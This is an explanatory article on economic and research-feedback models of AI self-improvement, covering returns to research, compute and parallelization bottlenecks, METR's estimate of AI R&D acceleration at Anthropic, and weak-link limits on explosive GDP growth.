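r × research effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better software > 1

One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It assumes that returns to research (r) are about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With those values, AI progress would keep speeding itself up if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

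For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic engineers later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That gain averages 9% a point, which would be enough only if r were about 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is too high, and that research gains less than engineers' output does because it also needs computing power. But AI's usefulness was rising over this period, so the latest points may have added more than the average.

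### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI can also improve AI by providing more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and estimates how likely each is to sustain acceleration on its own, assuming regulation and other human obstacles don't slow it down.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration alone | Room for improvement |
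|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and data | Months, to train a new model | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips | Many months, to make the chips | About 4 | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories with robots | Years, to build factories | Above 1 | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The estimate for chip technology starts from an r of about 5, measured by computing power per dollar. Forethought assumes that 60% of the input to chip research is thinking rather than equipment, which reduces r to 3. It doubles this because a company can use better chips to train smarter models as well as to run more of them, then cuts it to 4 because the easiest improvements are running out. It lowers the estimate a little more to account for experts who think current chip technology is near its limits. A probability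 of only 65% seems low for an r of 4, so it presumably reflects doubts about the whole method as well as the number.

For chip production, the argument is mostly theoretical. If robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r again, although Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

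Loops that are too weak to accelerate on their own can accelerate together. AI labor is software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, neither would accelerate alone, but the two together, with a total of 1.2, would. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough by itself would be 83%. Forethought's 75% is lower because one problem could weaken several loops at once, for example if extra intelligence didn't help much with research.

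### Do experiments need more computing power?

The software loop runs on a fixed stock of computers. AI can multiply the number of researchers, but they must all test their ideas on those same computers. This limit matters less if researchers can make do with fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu put this into the idea production function by splitting research effort, S, into two inputs:

S = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

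K is the computing power for experiments, and L is labor, which includes people and AI. γ is the weight on computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

The next table shows how much research effort rises when labor grows and computing power for experiments doesn't, with equal weights on the two.

| Rise in labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
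|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |

If σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only to a ceiling, here twice its starting level. Growth then accelerates indefinitely only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, which is that r has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on labor has to be above 1. With a third of the weight on labor, r would have to be above 3, unless the estimate of r already allows for fixed computing power, as Forethought's 1.2 does.

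To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research they want to do. If so, when computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, computing power per employee should rise by σ%. They collected 27 yearly observations from four AI companies. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, wages from company accounts and job postings, and computing prices from the cost of renting chips. Nobody publishes a history of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024.

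The first estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so AI labor could replace computing power quite easily. The second is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

The first estimate counts raw computing power as an input. The second instead counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, on the theory that an improvement found in a tiny model may not work in a huge one. The number of such experiments is the computing available for research divided by the computing needed for one large training run.

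In both versions, staff made up a shrinking share of costs, but this supports opposite conclusions about whether computing can replace people. Raw computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, so if companies spent a growing share of their money on it, they must have been using it in place of people. But training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share on experiments anyway, they must have been unable to use people instead.

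The data don't clearly favor either version. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ completely. This supports the second version, but that version relies much more on the guess about research computing. If research always gets a third as much computing as training, the number of large experiments never changes, and training computing appears on both sides of the regression. The estimate then depends on whether companies employed fewer people, for a given size of training run, when computing was cheap relative to wages. They didn't, but fast-growing companies might have kept hiring for many other reasons.

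Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The size of this ratio doesn't affect σ, because a constant error drops out of the regression, but a change in the ratio over the years could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Better software might also loosen the limit by letting the same computers run more experiments. If every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments they can run, both inputs grow together and the condition is again r above 1, whatever σ is. This doesn't work if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, because better software also makes those models effectively bigger. Even then, AI could help by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, though Whitfill and Wu assume it is no better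 at this than people are.

### How many researchers can work at once?

Research might also be impossible to divide among so many workers. The parallelization exponent, λ, accounts for some duplicated work, but it sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers work ten times as fast, and a million times as many work a thousand times as fast.

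Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right for very large numbers. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test one improvement before starting on the next. He adds a quantity called parallelization technology to the model, which limits how much research effort people or machines can usefully apply at once. Effective research effort is the smaller of this limit and the effort available.

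In AI research, part of the ceiling comes from experiments. Each step of a training run has to wait for earlier steps, so more computers allow more runs at once but don't make each run finish sooner. Coordination also limits how many AI researchers are useful, since they have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Some technologies raise the ceiling, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents.

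Trammell describes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling doesn't matter and the usual condition on r applies.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

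A simplified version shows how the third case can occur with a high r. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2, and AI labor doubles whenever software efficiency does. Suppose also that the ceiling already limits research and rises by a fixed percentage with each doubling of efficiency.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of efficiency | Change in the growth rate per doubling |
|---|---|
| 100% | +41% |
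| 68% | +19% |
| 41% | None |
| 19% | −16% |

The first three rows match Trammell's cases. In the third, the ceiling rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, growth slows even though r is 2. An r above 1 is necessary for acceleration in this model, but no longer sufficient.

Past data on r can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited progress in the past. If so, the ceiling had little effect on the data. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling can rise.

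AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results directly. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies also share the same biases, and he suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. His argument applies only to the number of AI researchers, and research can also speed up without adding more of them if each one becomes smarter.

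### The recursive reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev, borrows an idea from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev asks whether an improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller further improvement in the next development cycle:

R = share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity ÷ rate at which research gets harder

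The gain is how much a better AI system could speed up research if nothing held it back. The share of that gain achieved in practice is lower if, for instance, people take too long to review the AI's work or there aren't enough computers to test it. If R is above 1, improvements build on each other.

When AI does all the research and nothing is lost, the gain is λ, the rate at which research gets harder is β, and R equals r. R is useful mainly when those conditions fail. If r would be 2 under full automation but only 40% of the gain gets through, R is 0.8, so improvements fade.

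The model also includes the delay before an improvement takes effect in a new system. If R is 1.5, an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, however much research the company does. With six months between systems, the improvement would take at least ten months to double. An AI company could therefore pass the threshold without anyone noticing at first.

Self-amplification can also be temporary. In Burtsev's example, research gets harder without limit as one approach to AI nears the most it can achieve. If R starts at 2 and the gain stays constant, R falls to 1 when half of the possible progress is complete. A new approach could make more progress possible.

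Companies that learn from each other can cross the threshold together. In Burtsev's example, two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither can sustain acceleration alone, but the pair has an R of 1.1. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured R for a real company.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, without payment to METR, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing used for training, headcount and the use of AI.

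The main published evidence for METR's estimate of a doubled pace on well-specified tasks comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the 1.9 with an earlier figure of about 1.7 that left out the newest internal models.

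METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had influenced the early acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing hadn't caused the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

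Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result may not extend to messier work either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI progress could accelerate in the narrow skills that software research needs, many of which are easy to check automatically, but not in the broader skills that matter to the economy.

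Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress today would take about a tenfold boost to research labor. Model capability depends on software and training computing, so if only software sped up, it would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, that speedup would take the equivalent of four to nine times as much labor, the square of the software speedup. Her estimate is higher because faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

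The rise from fourfold to twelvefold would exceed the threshold of 15% per ECI point in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues if the models had gained fewer than about seven points in between. This assumes that both reports are accurate and that a boost to staff is equivalent to a boost to all research, so it's only a hint that feedback has become stronger.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI contributed less to the acceleration. If AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once that purchase is counted. METR's finding about computing power for training doesn't rule this out, because experiments have a separate budget.

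This dispute also bears on Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates. If σ were near zero, more productive researchers could hardly have doubled the pace without running many more experiments. So either labor can usefully replace some computing power, or Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew much faster than before. The second possibility would weaken the case that progress can accelerate with a fixed stock of computers, although better AI could still speed up progress by bringing in revenue to buy more computers.

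### One jump or a rising rate?

A doubled pace doesn't show that r or R is above 1. AI might have given research a one-time boost in productivity, as a new tool would, without starting a process that continues by itself.

The next table follows three hypothetical companies whose software progress has just doubled in speed. In all of them, λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so r is 1.25, and software efficiency was growing by 110% a year (continuously compounded) before the change. The figures show the pace of software progress as a multiple of the pace before the change.

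| What happens after the pace doubles | At first | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help stays constant | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Research effort grows twice as fast as before | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 16.7 |

At the first company, a constant boost speeds up progress at first, but the pace drifts back toward the old one because faster progress brings harder problems sooner. The company still keeps the extra progress it has made. As Cotra points out, AI's help must keep growing just to hold the pace at double. The third company is the only one where the pace rises without any growth in staff or computing power.

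A temporary rise can still look like the third row at first. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can at most double, no matter how much AI improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary rises growth spurts and think they are very likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others.

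METR's figure of 1.9 can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it compares the average pace in one period with that in another. The average would be 1.9 if the pace had jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, or if it had climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 over the year. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and little change otherwise, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

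A useful test would be to measure how long each equal gain in capability takes over several generations of models. If the time keeps shrinking while staff and computing power grow no faster than before, AI progress is speeding itself up. If it shrinks only when the company buys more computers, the feedback depends on money and chips. If it shrinks once and then starts to lengthen, AI gave research a one-time boost.

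## How much do sector differences change AI growth projections?

AI can speed up economic growth by improving software, chips, other technology and ordinary production. Each of these also lets the economy run more AI. Davidson and colleagues put all of them into one model, with separate returns to research for software, chips and everything else. With their figures, growth becomes hyperbolic once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. Using only the economy-wide returns would raise that threshold to about 65%.

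Both percentages assume that the tasks AI can't do never hold back the rest of the economy. Many economists reject that assumption, and dropping it changes the projections more than any difference between sectors does.

### Four feedback loops

The amount of AI labor in the model depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power a dollar buys, and how much the economy spends on computers. Suppose AI labor rises by 1%. That leads to a further rise in AI labor in four ways:

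- **Production.** AI does a share f_Y of the work. Output eventually rises by f_Y%, which pays for f_Y% more computers.
- **Software research.** AI does a share f_S of the research, so research effort rises by f_S%. Software efficiency then rises by f_S × r_S%, where r_S is the returns to research in software.
- **Chip research.** In the same way, computing power per dollar rises by f_H × r_H%.
- **General research.** TFP rises by f_A × r_A%. Including the extra capital that higher output pays for, the total gain is f_A × r_A/(1−α)%, where α is capital's share of income and 1−α is labor's.

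Growth becomes hyperbolic if these four gains add up to more than the original 1%:

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues use a labor share of 0.6. Their returns for chips and for general research come from Bloom and colleagues' estimates.

| Loop | r | Strength if AI does all the work | Automation needed if only this loop operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | – | 1 | About 100% |
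| Software research | 1 | 1 | About 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53 | Not enough even at 100% |

The four strengths add up to about 7.5, so the threshold is 1/7.5, or 13%. If AI works only in software and chip research, the strengths add up to 6 and the threshold rises to 17%.

### What the average would have hidden

Without software and chip research, only production and general research remain in the condition. Their combined strength is 1.53, which gives the threshold of 65%.

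Leaving out two loops accounts for some of the difference between 65% and 13%. If the model keeps all four loops but uses the economy's r of 0.32 for software and chips, the threshold is 46%. Using each sector's own returns lowers it to 13%.

Most of that reduction comes from chips. If r for chips is 1 instead of 5, the threshold is 28%. The right value is uncertain, partly because the estimate of 5 is based on progress in transistors per chip, while the model's r should be based on computing power per dollar. The TFP of the chip industry, which takes costs into account, implies an r of roughly 2.5 to 3.3 and a threshold of 17% to 20%.

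The economy-wide r matters very little here, though most of the debate has been about it. Correcting it for the double counting of computing would change the threshold by less than one percentage point.

### A singularity in six years

AI will probably not automate every sector equally. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in the other sectors. Starting from recent trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

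With an r of 1, software research alone is at the threshold, so the 5% elsewhere decides the outcome. It adds 0.25 through chips, 0.05 through production and less than 0.03 through general research, bringing the total to 1.33. The next table shows how this total and the 13% threshold depend on the returns.

| Returns to research | Threshold with equal automation everywhere | Total strength in the simulated case |
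|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' figures | 13% | 1.33 |
| r for chips is 1 instead of 5 | 28% | 1.13 |
| r for software is 0.5 instead of 1 | 14% | 0.83 |
| r for software is 2 instead of 1 | 12% | 2.33 |
| r for general research is 0.64 instead of 0.32 | 12% | 1.35 |

Returns to chip research matter most when AI automates every sector equally, while returns to software research matter most when AI automates software research first. In the simulated case, r for software has to be above 0.67. This threshold is well within the range of estimates, so r could be on either side of it.

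The simulation also assumes that AI does all software research, including any experiments and decisions that now slow it down. If AI did only 60% of the research, the total strength would be 0.93 and there would be no singularity.

If the total strength is only slightly above the threshold of 1, growth can take a very long time to speed up noticeably. The six-year figure therefore depends on the fast starting pace of AI progress as well as on the returns to research.

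### Projections that treat returns differently

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of AI and the economy, treats software and hardware research separately, as Davidson and colleagues' model does. It leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. This omission matters little by Davidson and colleagues' figures, because removing general research from their condition raises the threshold only from 13% to 14%.

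GATE differs more in how it handles investment. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption, computers, research and other capital, and pays extra to expand the stock of computers or other capital quickly. Users can also limit how efficient hardware can become, make human tasks harder to replace, or have investors start out unsure of what AI will be able to do. GATE can therefore produce slower growth than a model with the same returns to research but without these obstacles.

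In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their projection on the growth of total research effort, without estimating returns by sector. They put that growth at under 5% a year worldwide. AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, so once the two are similar in size, total research effort will grow far faster than it does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

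In the idea production function, that argument doesn't depend on whether φ is positive or negative. With λ = 1, how far a technology advances depends on the total research done, for any value of φ. A century of research growing at 4.3% a year, the American rate since the 1930s, adds up to as much as a decade in which research effort slightly more than doubles every year. With λ = 0.5, effort would have to nearly triple every year to produce the same advance. These figures assume that φ and λ stay constant and that AI can replace every kind of research input.

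MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the speed-up would be uneven. They expect it to be larger in mathematics and computational biology, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, than in particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

Trammell and Korinek use both kinds of estimate in their review. With the economy-wide r of about one third, automating research doesn't produce explosive growth if people still do the rest of the work. It raises long-run growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5%.

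AI could still cause a temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A boom in research could also bring forward the automation of production, and once machines can do all production, even low returns to research are enough for hyperbolic growth.

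Trammell and Korinek also consider the r of 5 for chips and an r above 1 for software, and conclude that these values could make growth explosive through research alone. But they warn that research might need information that only real economic activity provides, such as what workers learn on the job. The size of the economy would then limit research, however many virtual researchers there were.

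### Slow tasks hold back the whole

A hospital with perfect billing software still needs nurses, so better billing can't make it much more productive if nursing doesn't improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI, which they treated as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti develop the idea into the main objection to forecasts of explosive growth. They call the tasks that improve slowly "weak links".

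How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. If σ is below 1, then

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and apply the formula to software (about 2% of GDP) and to half of all human work (about a third of GDP). The table adds Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold and a case in which AI takes over 95% of the economy.

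| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | GDP multiplied by, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 13% | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 1, GDP becomes infinite in every row. Davidson and colleagues' condition, as given above, corresponds to that case, because another 1% of AI labor adds the same percentage to output or research however much AI there already is. If σ is 0.3, unlimited AI labor in 13% of production raises GDP by 6% once, and growth then returns to its old rate.

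The same applies to research. If AI did 20% of chip research, measured by cost, and σ were 0.3, unlimited AI labor would raise research effort by only about 10%. With an r of 5, chips would eventually be about 1.6 times as good as they would otherwise be, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating.

### How strong is the evidence for weak links?

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". For American private business, they put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If σ were 1 and all tasks were equally important, capital would have received 81% of income in 2023. The much smaller rise suggests that tasks become a smaller part of total costs after machines make them cheap, as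 one would expect with a low σ.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but never taken on new tasks. This result depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. In their baseline, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation was half as fast as estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

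Other evidence on σ is mixed. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young (2025), who estimates the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.5. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 for tasks but note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

### Growth with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then let better technology speed up automation, and automation speed up research. They consider two futures. In one, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

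| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Strength of feedback (above 1 means explosive) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| When income becomes infinite | Only if machines can eventually do every task | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

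These figures come from a March 2026 draft, which warns that the numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July critique, gives 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest scenario, a figure that probably comes from a later version of the draft.

The explosion in Jones and Tonetti's model is slow even though the model includes high returns to research in computing. The model uses the economy-wide φ of −2 in both futures, but this φ describes a general stock of ideas. Each 1% increase in that stock makes machines about 4% better in the first future and 10% better in the second, so the returns to research for machines are about 1.4 and 3.3. The second value is well above 1, and the explosion still takes about 40 years from the model's start in 2020.

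Weak links account for part of the delay. A rough formula in Jones and Tonetti's appendix, which leaves out some of the dynamics, gives 23 years instead of 40:

years until infinite income = 1 ÷ ((strength of feedback − 1) × starting growth rate)

The starting growth rate also matters a lot in the formula. If growth started at 42% instead of 4.2%, the explosion would take a little over two years. Davidson and colleagues start from the rapid progress of AI, while Jones and Tonetti start from the much slower growth of the whole economy, so their dates would be far apart even if they agreed on the strength of the feedback.

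Long-run growth also depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti give as examples running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks remain, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. But in the projection based on private business, growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not such tasks exist, so for a long time growth figures alone won't show whether they do.

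### How fast would automation have to advance?

Davidson and colleagues' answer to the objection is that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The task model in Trammell and Korinek's review shows roughly what "fast enough" means. Human tasks don't hold back the rest as long as

AI workers ÷ human workers ≤ tasks AI can do ÷ tasks only people can do

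Suppose there are 100 human workers, σ is 0.5, and one AI worker does as much as one person on any task it can do. The table shows total output, measured as the number of people needed to produce it without AI.

| AI workers | Output if AI can always do 90% of tasks | Output if AI's share of tasks keeps up | Share of tasks AI must be able to do to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
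| 9,900 | 5,500 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 99,900 | 9,250 | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | Unlimited | 100% |

If AI can never do more than 90% of the tasks, output can't exceed 10,000, however many AI workers there are. But if AI's share of tasks rises fast enough, an elasticity below 1 makes no difference.

Once AI labor is plentiful, output can grow only as fast as the remaining human tasks allow. If people themselves don't become more numerous or more productive,

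maximum growth rate = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.3, output can grow 30% a year only if the human-only share shrinks by 21% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share shrank by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2023, so automation would have to proceed roughly 12 times as fast. For growth to keep accelerating, the share would have to shrink ever faster, and for output to become infinite within six years, it would have to reach zero by then. The 5% automation in Davidson and colleagues' simulation therefore couldn't stay at 5%.

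*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI's ability to do new kinds of research tasks from its efficiency, the number of AI researchers that a given amount of computing power can run. Growth slows if people's share of the tasks shrinks too slowly. It also slows if efficiency stops improving, even if AI keeps taking on more tasks, because the number of AI researchers then stops growing.

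The elasticity and the pace of automation therefore matter more than any sector's returns to research. Raising r for chips from 1 to 5 cuts the automation threshold by about half, whereas lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 means no fixed level of automation below 100% is enough. High returns for chips and software still help increase the supply of AI labor, but they can't make up for tasks that only people can do.

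*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, the tasks that limit total output even when other tasks are automated. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks growth can accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these tasks. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because they expect automation to arrive sooner than Jones assumes.

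### Forecasts for the next few years

Korinek, who worked on Davidson and colleagues' model, and Jones, who worked on the weak-links model, have also built a model together. Korinek and colleagues published it in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It covers the American economy up to 2030 in three scenarios, and they don't assign probabilities to them.

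| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% that year. Very little of this growth comes from faster research, which raises labor productivity by well under 1% in every scenario because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. Growth can therefore exceed 10% without high returns to research if AI takes over existing work quickly enough.

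Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low. Their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could remove some physical bottlenecks.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but expect it to take a long and unpredictable time to affect GDP.
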